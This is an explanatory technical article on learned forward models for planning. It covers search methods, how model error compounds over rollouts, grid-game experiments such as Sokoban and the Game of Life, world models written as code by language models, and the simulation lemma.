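# Learned forward models for planning: how accurate they must be, and whether predicting reward is enough

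## What a forward model is and how planners use it

A forward model takes the state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state, the reward, or both. A planner queries a forward model about actions nobody has taken yet, and uses the predictions to choose an action or to improve a rule for choosing actions. Chess programs have planned this way for decades, using the rules of the game as the forward model. When nobody can write down the rules, a computer can learn a forward model from experience, but its predictions will contain errors.

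*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a forward model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Learned forward models are now commonly called "world models", although the paper acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

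### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. Its standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

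Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. The three cells in between are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, from top to bottom. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

A policy is a rule, such as "always move down", that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from that state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always moving down gives $s_3$ a value of 1, $s_2$ a value of 0.9 and $s_1$ a value of 0.81. The discount affects behaviour. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent has no reason to prefer either direction until it is next to the goal, and with $\gamma = 1$ up and down are equally good in $s_2$, because a later reward counts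 as much as an earlier one.

Nobody has to add up whole futures to find these numbers. The Bellman update computes the value of a state from the values of its neighbours:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

If every value in the column starts at zero, the first sweep of updates sets $s_3$ to 1, the second sets $s_2$ to 0.9, the third sets $s_1$ to 0.81, and further sweeps change nothing. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount $\gamma$, so the values converge to those of the best policy whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

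### Given and learned models

The update requires $p$ and $R$, which together form a forward model. For the column, the whole model fits in a table with six entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the three cells.

*AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) points out that every computer game contains a forward model, since the game could not run without one. A planner also needs the model to be fast, because it will simulate many futures for each real decision, and copyable, so that hypothetical moves do not disturb the live game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches using the true rules, while its successor MuZero learns its model.

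To learn a model, one records transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and fits a function, now usually a neural network, so that it assigns high probability to the recorded outcomes. A learned model can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Murphy notes that good methods without a model use millions of frames to learn an Atari game that people pick up in minutes. However, the planner may query the model at states the data never covered, where the predictions may be worthless. The usual remedy is to repeat a cycle of planning with the current model, acting, adding the new experience to the data, and fitting the model again.

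Planners mostly use a model to generate rollouts. A rollout is a sequence of simulated steps in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. The planning horizon is the number of steps a planner simulates ahead.

### Planning at the moment of decision

Decision-time planning uses the model to choose the next action from the current state. The simplest method is breadth-first search. The agent imagines every action from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, until it reaches a fixed depth, where it can use an estimate of value to account for what happens later. It then takes the first action on the best path. In the column, three steps of lookahead mean eight action sequences. With four actions and ten steps there are more than a million, and randomness in the environment multiplies the count again. Exhaustive search is still useful in some games. The General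 Video Game AI framework is a collection of over a hundred small arcade and puzzle games that allow a program 40 milliseconds per move. *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that some of the best programs pool their time at the start of a puzzle game to run a breadth-first search for an exact solution.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its simulations unevenly. Each simulation walks down a tree of imagined states, and at each state $s$ it picks the action with the largest

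$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return so far from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that action there, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore favors actions that have done well or that it has hardly tried. When it reaches a new state, it adds the state to the tree, estimates its value with a rollout or a value function, and averages the result into $Q$ for every action along the path. Some versions use a learned policy $P(s,a)$, called a prior, to guide which actions the search tries first, and replace the exploration term with $c\,P(s,a)\sqrt{N(s)}/(1+N(s,a))$. An action with a tiny prior may then get almost no simulations.

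Rolling horizon evolution (RHEA) evolves whole action sequences instead of building a tree. In the standard version that Gaina and colleagues describe, it starts with a population of random action sequences of fixed length, plays each one through the forward model and scores the final state. A win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and any other state gets the game score scaled to lie between them. RHEA then recombines and mutates the better sequences, scores the offspring, and repeats this until time runs out. The agent plays the first action of the best sequence and starts the process again. In the simplest form, according to *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing* (2017), the population is a single sequence and mutation is the only way to explore the search space.

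Model predictive control (MPC) comes from control engineering and suits continuous actions such as the torques on a robot's joints. It plans a short action sequence, executes some or all of it, and plans again from the new observation. In *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of how well learned models generalise, the agent executed all 25 planned steps before replanning. Many systems choose their action sequences with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each with a rollout, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to them, and repeats.

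RHEA and this form of MPC share a weakness. Both score fixed action sequences, in which later actions cannot depend on the results of earlier ones. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going down first gives a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads, on a coin flip, to one of two states. The correct second move is up in one state and down in the other, and it gives a reward of 30, while the wrong move gives nothing. Every fixed sequence that begins with up therefore averages 15, so the planner goes down. A tree search that branches on the coin flip can choose the correct second move in each state, so it goes up and gets 30. Replanning often reduces this problem, but it cannot help here because the agent has already gone down by the time it replans.

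### Planning in the background

Background planning trains a policy or value function on imagined experience generated by the model. To choose an action, the agent just consults the policy. Dyna is the classic example. After each real step, the agent updates its action values from what happened, stores the transition in its model, and then makes several extra updates on transitions drawn from the model.

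Suppose an agent walks down the column for the first time, and each update fully replaces the old value. Only the last real step brings a reward, so only the value of $s_3$ changes. If Dyna next replays the move from $s_2$ and then the one from $s_1$, the values of those states become 0.9 and 0.81 with no further steps in the real environment. A wrong entry in the model would spread through the values in the same way.

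Decision-time planning is slower at each move than background planning, but it can take on a new reward function without retraining a policy. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two in domains that call for fast responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms. With modern forms of both, decision-time planning could match or beat it when the agent learned as it planned or transferred to a new task. Many systems combine the two. MuZero, for example, uses tree search to pick moves and to produce training targets for its policy.

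### What the model learns to predict

A state-predicting model is trained to predict the next state or observation, which in a video game may mean every pixel of the next frame. The model can serve any goal that can be defined on the predicted states, but its training treats all parts of the state alike. This can lead to a problem researchers call objective mismatch. Murphy describes how a network of limited size may use its capacity to predict the background of an image, because getting the background right lowers the average error more than getting one small moving object right.

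A reward-relevant model is trained only to predict quantities such as reward, value and policy, not the next state. It still passes an internal state from one imagined step to the next, but training doesn't require that state to resemble the real one. MuZero is the best-known example. Its dynamics model learns solely from predicting future rewards, values and policies (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In the column example, such a model could work without representing cells, as long as it predicted a reward of 1 after the right number of downward moves. Some models mix the two approaches by adding a target for the next internal state.

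### Three ways to measure a model

The easiest measure to compute is one-step error, the distance $\|\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|$ between the predicted next state and the actual one, averaged over transitions the model did not train on. It does not require a planner.

Multi-step error compares a predicted rollout of $H$ steps with what actually happened under the same actions, for instance as $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|\hat{s}_t - s_t\|^2$. It includes compounding error, the growth of prediction error along a rollout because later predictions start from earlier mistakes. According to a bound in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if one step can stretch the gap between two states by at most a factor $L$ greater than 1, a one-step error of $\epsilon$ can grow roughly like $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $L = 1.5$ and ten steps, that is about 115 times the original error in the worst case.

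The remaining measure is the planning score, which is the total reward or number of successes when a planner uses the model to act in the true environment. A related measure is regret, the gap between the plan selected using the model and the best one available. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) drew 300 five-step action sequences for each test case, used the model to select one, and checked in the simulator how much worse it was than the best of the 300. Models with similar one-step errors had quite different regrets.

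Users care about the planning score, but it depends on much besides the model. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested one published model on a simple two-room navigation task. Changing how the test constructed its goals cut the success rate from 84% to 8%, with the same weights, planner and fifty episodes. Prediction errors are also hard to compare across models. *AnyGoal* measures each model's error in the space that model predicts, and a distance between pixels can't be converted into a distance between internal codes.

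The measures also rank models differently. Singh compared three versions of the navigation model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. Versions with lower error planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the two most accurate versions ended up farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. This result comes from one task and one training seed, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which the model with the higher one-step error planned better.

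So how accurate a forward model must be depends on the planner. Hamrick and colleagues note that the literature is contradictory, with long rollouts hurting performance in some systems because errors compound, and deeper search continuing to help in others.

The harm a model error does also depends on which prediction is wrong. For example, two models of the column might each get one of the six entries wrong by a single cell. The first predicts that moving up from $s_3$ lands in $s_1$ instead of $s_2$. The best action in every cell is still down, so the error does no harm. The second predicts that moving down from $s_2$ leaves the agent where it is. In this model, no path from $s_1$ reaches the goal, so planning gives no reason to prefer down to up.

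Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, produced the same effect on a larger scale, in an 8×8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the twelve numbers that describe the state are irrelevant to the task. They added noise to the irrelevant half in one model and mostly to the relevant half in another, and matched the models' total multi-step error to within 1%. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first model, as often as with a perfect one, and 37% of the time with the second. The gap was this large partly because the planner scored imagined states with an exact table of values that depended only on the relevant numbers, so errors in the irrelevant half could not affect its decisions. Those errors could affect a planner that relies on a learned value function over the whole state.

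## How accurate a learned model had to be in grid-world games

Wang, Fan and Huang added errors to their models by hand. Other researchers have trained models on recorded play of grid games, given them to a planner, and compared the planner's score with its score using the true rules. Grid games suit this test because the true rules are available and each cell's predicted content is either right or wrong.

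### Predicting one cell at a time

The obvious way to learn a grid game is to train a network that takes in the whole grid and outputs the whole next grid. Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues (2019), in *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning*, tried something easier. A local forward model predicts the next content of one cell from the current contents of that cell and its neighbours. Applying it to every cell gives the next grid. If $T_t(x,y)$ is the content of a cell at time $t$, $N_t(x,y)$ is the content of its neighbourhood and $a_t$ is the player's action, the model is a single function $f$ with

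$$T_{t+1}(x,y) = f\big(N_t(x,y),\, a_t\big)$$

A local learner gets more training examples from the same data. One observed transition on a 30×30 grid gives it 900 examples, each with nine inputs and one output if the neighbourhood is a 3×3 square, whereas a whole-grid learner gets one example with 900 inputs and 900 outputs. The learned local function also works on a grid of any size. However, the method assumes that nothing outside the neighbourhood affects the cell. Lucas and colleagues trained a whole-grid neural network for comparison, and it was still inaccurate on 30×30 grids after 100,000 transitions, although they describe that attempt as preliminary.

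### The Game of Life game

Conway's Game of Life satisfies the locality assumption exactly. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Lucas and colleagues turned it into a game by letting a player flip one cell, or none, before each update, with the number of live cells as the score. They applied the flip outside the model, so the model only had to learn the update rule. A cell and its eight neighbours, each alive or dead, can form $2^9 = 512$ patterns, so the complete forward model is a table with 512 entries.

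Because the table was so small, they could control how much of the rule the model had. Their simplest learner memorised the outcome of each pattern it had met and predicted "dead" for all the others. RHEA then used the model to plan 20 steps ahead in games lasting 100 steps. As the number of known patterns went up, prediction errors fell in roughly a straight line, but the score rose slowly until the model had about 80% of the patterns, and then rose fast.

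The table is more accurate than the share of patterns it contains suggests, because it predicts "dead" for any missing pattern, and that is usually right. Only 140 of the 512 patterns lead to a live cell, so even an empty table is right for 73% of them. The score starts to rise sharply when a fifth of the patterns are still missing. If those are a random sample, about 28 entries are wrong at that point, or between 5% and 6% of the table.

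Planning with a decision tree, which can generalise to patterns it has not met, reached about 80% of perfect-model performance after the tree had observed a single transition. The memorising learner had learned the full rule after 20 transitions.

Lucas and colleagues also tuned the planner's settings 100 times for each of two models, one with all 512 patterns and one with 480, allowing plans of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The tuning favoured long plans with the complete model and shorter ones with the incomplete model. Even after tuning, the planner did clearly worse with the incomplete model. By the same calculation as before, 32 missing patterns mean about nine wrong entries, or less than 2% of the table.

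Small errors can matter because they compound. In these grid-world games, one wrong cell can affect nine cells at the next step and 25 at the step after that, so a planner that compares the predicted scores of two long plans is partly comparing prediction errors.

### Aliens and Missile Command

The same method failed on two arcade games. In Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending enemies. In Missile Command, the player protects cities from falling missiles. A standard RHEA planner with the true rules wins Aliens and the first level of Missile Command every time. Lucas and colleagues found that with the learned 3×3 models, the planner played no better than a random player, and sometimes worse.

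One difficulty was the number of patterns. A cell in Aliens can have seven different contents, which makes over 40 million 3×3 patterns, or about 2 million after removing those that cannot occur in the game, such as patterns with two player ships. In 1,000 games, the agents met at most 2,300 different patterns. For any other pattern, the model assumed that nothing would change.

However, more data would not have solved the main problem in Aliens, because the enemies move left or right as a group and a 3×3 snapshot does not show their direction. The same snapshot can therefore have two different outcomes, and the model must get one of them wrong. Lucas and colleagues suggested using larger neighbourhoods or several consecutive frames as input.

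In Missile Command, the hand-written scoring rules caused an additional problem. The player's ship can leave the screen and come back, but the rules treated a missing ship as a lost game. Even with perfect predictions of the grid, the planner would have avoided leaving the screen, although doing so is harmless.

### Sokoban, where mistakes are permanent

*Learning Local Forward Models on Unforgiving Games* (Dockhorn, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) calls a game unforgiving if a single wrong decision can lead to an irreversible loss. Sokoban is unforgiving because the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level may then be impossible to finish. In the Game of Life game, a player who flips the wrong cell loses some points but can recover.

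The distinction matters for a planner that replans from the real state after every move. A wrong prediction may cause one poor move, which leaves the planner with most of its options in a forgiving game, but in an unforgiving game it may no longer be able to win.

Dockhorn and colleagues recorded a random player on ten Sokoban levels, playing each level 100 times for 100 steps. They trained memorising tables and decision trees on these records. The neighbourhood was either a cross or a square and extended one, two or three cells from the centre. They then tested the models on one easy and ten hard levels that were not in the training data. The planner was RHEA with a single 40-step plan, which it revised 40 times per move. It scored a plan by the number of boxes on targets at the end. As a baseline, they gave the planner a model that always predicts no change.

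This is a selection of their results. The score is the average number of boxes on targets.

| Model | Easy level: cells correct | Easy level: score | Hard levels: cells correct | Hard levels: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 100% | 2.96 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Decision tree, cross, two cells | 99.91% | 1.11 | 99.97% | 0.80 |
| Decision tree, square, two cells | 99.75% | 1.06 | 99.88% | 0.63 |
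| Decision tree, square, one cell | 99.72% | 0.00 | 99.75% | 0.63 |
| Decision tree, cross, one cell | 99.59% | 0.00 | 99.73% | 0.67 |
| Memorising table, cross, one cell | 99.30% | 0.73 | 99.65% | 0.64 |
| Memorising table, cross, two cells | 97.99% | 0.42 | 98.94% | 0.65 |
| Nothing changes | not reported | 0.40 | not reported | 0.64 |

On the easy level, the best learned model predicted 99.91% of cells correctly, but the planner scored little more than a third as much with it as with the true rules. The hard levels are a weak test because the scores there were low and close together. The planner placed an average of 0.89 boxes with the true rules, 0.80 with the learned model and 0.64 with a model that had no knowledge of the game.

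More accurate models did not always score higher. A tree with 99.59% of cells correct scored 0.00 on the easy level, while a memorising table with 99.30% scored 0.73. Both used a cross-shaped neighbourhood that extends one cell, which is too small for Sokoban. When the player walks into a box, the result depends on what is behind the box, two cells from the player. Without that cell, a model can't determine the result. The memorising table predicted the most frequent outcome in its records, and the tree predicted whichever outcome it had recorded first. The tree's way of choosing may be why both one-cell trees scored zero, but Dockhorn and colleagues did not test this.

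A larger neighbourhood also has a drawback. The memorising table held 5,000 patterns with the smallest neighbourhood and 303,200 with the largest. New levels contain many patterns missing from such a table, and for those it predicts no change by default.

### What 99.97% means over a whole plan

Per-cell accuracy makes Sokoban models look better than they are, because most cells stay the same at each step. A move changes at most three cells: the one the player leaves, the one the player enters, and the one a box slides into. On a 100-cell grid, a useless model that always predicts no change still gets at least 97% of cells right, so a perfect model scores at most three percentage points higher.

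What remains also adds up over a plan. Assume again a grid of 100 cells. The best model's 99.97% accuracy on the hard levels means 0.03 wrong cells per step, and over a 40-step plan

$$100 \times 40 \times (1 - 0.9997) = 1.2$$

wrong cells. At its 99.91% on the easy level, the figure is 3.6. If errors occurred independently, about 30% of imagined plans on the hard levels would contain no error at all, and about 3% on the easy level. For 90% of plans to be free of errors, the model would need to get about 99.997% of cells right.

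These numbers are probably optimistic. After one wrong cell, the model's next input may be a pattern that never occurs in the real game. The accuracy figures also come from random play, and a planner that pushes boxes towards targets reaches positions that a random player rarely reaches.

However, a plan can be good even if some of the predictions behind it are wrong. Dockhorn and colleagues show an example in which a learned model correctly predicted the results of nine moves of a solution but got the tenth wrong. After the eleventh move, the predicted grid contained several copies of the player and a box stuck in a corner. The model had still correctly predicted that a box would reach a target, so a planner that followed the plan would have scored the point.

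The learned models might have performed better with plans shorter than 40 steps. Dockhorn and colleagues chose that length by tuning the planner with the true rules, but in the Game of Life game, shorter plans worked better with a flawed model.

### Better models and better search

A local model had done much better at Sokoban a year earlier. In *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, Dittadi, Bolander and Winther (2018) trained a small neural network for each action to predict what changes in the 5×5 block around the player. The model leaves everything outside the block unchanged, so it cannot make extra players appear in a distant part of the grid.

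They also collected better data than a random player would. Their agent preferred the action it had tried least often in the current block, and used its own model to plan routes to blocks it had never seen. It trained on a single 9×14 level with six boxes. After about 60,000 steps, the model was good enough to solve most of the randomly generated new levels, including 30×30 levels with eight boxes. Training on a simple level with two boxes instead made its predictions of new situations much worse, because that level contained too few of the game's interactions.

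Dittadi and colleagues used breadth-first search, or A* (a search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal) on the largest levels. Both continue until they find a complete solution, so the model can be wrong about many other positions as long as that solution is correct from start to finish. Without further learning, they could also change the goal to placing a box next to each target. The levels, data, model and planner all differ from those of Dockhorn and colleagues, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from accuracy. But Dockhorn and colleagues' planner placed fewer than one box even with the true rules, so it needed replacing however accurate the model was.

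Search also complicates the results of *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (Dockhorn and Lucas, 2020), which tested local models on nine games from the General Video Game AI collection. This time the agent worked out the tiles from pixels and learned to predict rewards. In Labyrinth, a maze with spike traps, it won every run on all five levels after training on only two. Planners with the true rules won at most 20% of their runs. A learned model cannot be more accurate than the true rules, so the difference must come from the search. The agent kept extending one breadth-first search over many game steps, which the other planners apparently did not do.

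The agent played badly in games with random enemies. In Gold Digger, it averaged 7.45 points on the first level, compared with 130 to 165 for planners with the true rules and 4.8 for random play. The model sampled the next content of each cell separately, so an enemy that could move in four directions might appear in two cells at once or vanish. The learned reward model also failed to predict the benefit of collecting coins and diamonds, so the agent wandered. In Sokoban, no planner won more than 20% of its runs on any level, even with the true rules.

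Bamford and Lucas (2020) showed in *Neural Game Engine* that a neural network can learn some of these games without visible error. Their network turns each tile of the image into a list of numbers, exchanges information between neighbouring tiles, and converts the result back into pixels. In Sokoban it needed at least two rounds of exchange per game step so that information about a wall behind a box could reach the player. With one round, accuracy levelled off much lower. During training they also fed the network its own predictions as inputs, which taught it to cope with small errors in a rollout.

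Tile accuracy is given as an F1 score, which is 1 when every tile is right. Over 100-step rollouts, four of the ten games, including Sokoban, scored 1.0, and another four scored 0.97 or 0.98. The Sokoban model also stayed at 1.0 for 500 steps on grids of up to 100×100, much larger than those it had trained on. Aliens, which has random shots and enemies that enter from an unmarked place, scored only 0.73.

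In the game Clusters, the network predicted every tile correctly, but its reward F1 was 0.0. A planner using that model would predict each future state perfectly but have no information about which one to prefer. Bamford and Lucas show that very high accuracy is possible in deterministic games with local rules, but they did not run a planner with any of their models, so they do not show how that accuracy affects play.

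Neither 80% of patterns nor 99.97% of cells should be treated as a general requirement. The Game of Life and Sokoban scores come from one simple planner that revises a single action sequence, and the Sokoban result with the largest differences comes from one level. The researchers also wrote the score functions themselves, and counting boxes on targets can reward a push that makes the level unsolvable. A planner that recognised such traps might need a more accurate model to use that knowledge, or it might avoid some of the moves that the model's errors lead the current planner to make.

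### Models written as program code

Researchers have since used large language models to build forward models for grid games. The language model writes the rules as a program, and an ordinary planner runs the program to look ahead. A rule such as "a box moves if the cell behind it is free" takes a few lines of code and applies to every cell of every level. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) used this approach on deterministic grid games including Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player rearranges the rules, but its planner also relied on a small set of concepts that people had designed for each domain. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported that, as of May 2025, models of this kind had been limited to text and grid worlds. It combined many small programs to model two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

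Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and five recorded games, and had it write a Python program that modeled the game. They tested the program on every recorded transition and returned the failed tests to Gemini until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. In all five games without hidden information, four of them played on grids, MCTS with the learned program did about as well as MCTS with the true rules. They had invented two of these games, so Gemini could not have known them. The method had more trouble with gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, where the program got only about 75% of test transitions right after 500 calls to Gemini.

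A learned model written as code may lack a whole rule, and a few errors scattered over the grid are no longer the typical failure. Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrated this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using a small chess-like game on a 5×5 board. He added a rule that if the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners, because those games reach 100 moves more often.

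A program without the rule can agree with every transition in a sample of random games. If the rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, a sample of $N$ games misses it with probability

$$(1-r)^N$$

For $r = 0.025$ and 40 games, this is about 36%. Aguilar Martín then measured how much the missing rule hurt play, using a hand-written program that lacked only that rule. Its planner won 40.4% of 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half. When both sides had the full rules, the figure was 49.5%. Yet the incomplete program was correct on more than 98% of the states its planner visited.

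The full procedure, with a language model writing the program, gave a similar result. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the instructions and ran the procedure 20 times. Nine programs passed the accuracy check, all in runs where the rule had not decided any of the sampled games. These nine won 34.5% of their games. Extra example transitions did not help, because the language model translated the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed, and play was almost as good as with the true rules.

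In simpler games with complete instructions, he found no such gap. For tic-tac-toe, he compared the program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect a planner. So the accuracy check can work well, but it needs to cover the situations that arise in competent play. Dockhorn and colleagues had measured their Sokoban models on random play too.

An agent can also check its model while it plays. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. A coding agent wrote a Python model of each game. A supplied program could carry out a plan one action at a time, compare each predicted frame with the real one, and stop at the first difference. The check limits how far the agent follows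 a wrong prediction, but it can't undo the last move. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 games.

The replay check is far stricter than the standard in the 2019 experiments. It requires all 64×64 cells in a frame to match. A model with 99.97% of cells correct would average about one wrong cell per frame and fail almost immediately.

Whether the agent needs such an exact model is less clear. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared agents that had to keep an exactly checked program with agents that only had to keep a written description of the game. Both groups could write short scripts. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agents with checked programs scored 2 to 13 points higher on a 100-point scale that rewards finishing levels in few actions. Switching to the stronger language model or letting it reason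 for longer often made a larger difference. The agents with checked programs also had ready-made templates and tools, so accuracy may not explain all of their advantage.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent with the checked program completed all 183 levels. The agent with only a written description also completed them all at the highest reasoning setting, at less than a third of the computing cost by Rodionov's measure. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so it may have been trained on them. If so, it would have had less need for a model built during play.

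## How a prediction error changes the chosen action, or leaves it alone

A planner chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so a prediction error affects the decision only if it changes which action ranks first.

Suppose action A would give a return of 10 and action B a return of 9. A model that predicts 15 for A and 14 for B is wrong by 5 on both, but the planner still picks A. A model that predicts 9.4 for A and 9.6 for B is wrong by only 0.6 on each, but the planner picks B. The more accurate model leads to the worse choice because it underestimates A and overestimates B by a total of 1.2, which is more than the true difference of 1 between the actions, called the action gap.

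If no predicted return is wrong by more than $e$, the planner always chooses correctly when the gap between the true returns of the best and second-best actions is larger than $2e$. When it chooses wrongly, it loses at most $2e$. Mistakes are therefore easy to make when the gap is small, but they lose little return. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that noise in value estimates does real harm only when it is about as large as the gap.

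If the error in the predicted difference between A and B follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a planner facing a gap of 0.1 picks the worse action 46% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.05. With a gap of 3, it almost never picks the worse action, and the average loss is 0.004. The loss is much higher in between, at 0.16 for a gap of 1.

However, if a model overrates a whole region of states, a clearly bad action can look best because it leads there. Widening the gaps between action values might help. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modified the Bellman update to keep the best action the same but increase the difference between its value and the others, which considerably improved performance in experiments.

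### The simulation lemma

A planner compares returns, but a forward model's errors are in next states and rewards. The simulation lemma uses the size of those errors to bound how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the true environment. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof.

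Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible value is $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, the model's expected reward in every state is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and its predicted next-state probabilities are within L1 distance $\varepsilon_P$ of the true ones. The L1 distance is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities. It counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$ means that the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability.

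Write $V$ for the policy's true values and $\hat V$ for its values in the model. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = \hat R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum \hat P\,V$, gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[R(s) - \hat R(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

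The reward term is at most $\varepsilon_R$.

The term with $P - \hat P$ is at most $\gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every $V(s')$ does not change the term. Subtracting $V_{\max}/2$ leaves values between $-V_{\max}/2$ and $V_{\max}/2$, which halves the bound from $\gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}$.

The last term is $\gamma$ times an average of the value errors in the next states. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Putting the pieces together:

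$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}}{2} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_R = 0$ and $V_{\max} = 100$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 \times 50}{0.01} = 49.5$$

If a model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value might be off by half the full range of values. The possible error depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, values range from 0 to 10, and the same transition error gives a bound of 0.45, or 4.5% of the range.

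The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a planner picks between policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the true environment and $\hat\pi$ the best one in the model. The loss from using $\hat\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The other two are value errors, and the lemma bounds each of them, so the loss is at most twice the bound. Here that is 99 out of a possible 100, which is a very weak guarantee.

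### Why the worst case is usually too pessimistic

Some of the pessimism comes from the proof. It allows the model to misplace a fresh half percent of the probability at every step, without checking how much is left to misplace. After 200 steps the running total reaches 100%, and then it keeps growing. Lobel and Parr tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states instead. Each step preserves at least $1 - \varepsilon_P/2$ of the overlap, so after 200 steps at least $0.995^{200}$, or 37%, remains. This leads to a lower bound:

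$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

In the worked example it gives 33.1 instead of 49.5.

No general bound can be lower than this, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In the true environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 0.5% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. The true value is 100 and the predicted value is 66.9. Reaching the bound requires every error to lead to the worst possible state, with no chance of recovery. If all the available actions carried the same false risk, the planner would underestimate them all but still choose the right one.

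An exact version of the lemma shows which errors count. Jamieson, in a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, states it for a model with correct rewards:

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,\big(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi\big)^{-1} \big(P - \hat P\big) V^\pi$$

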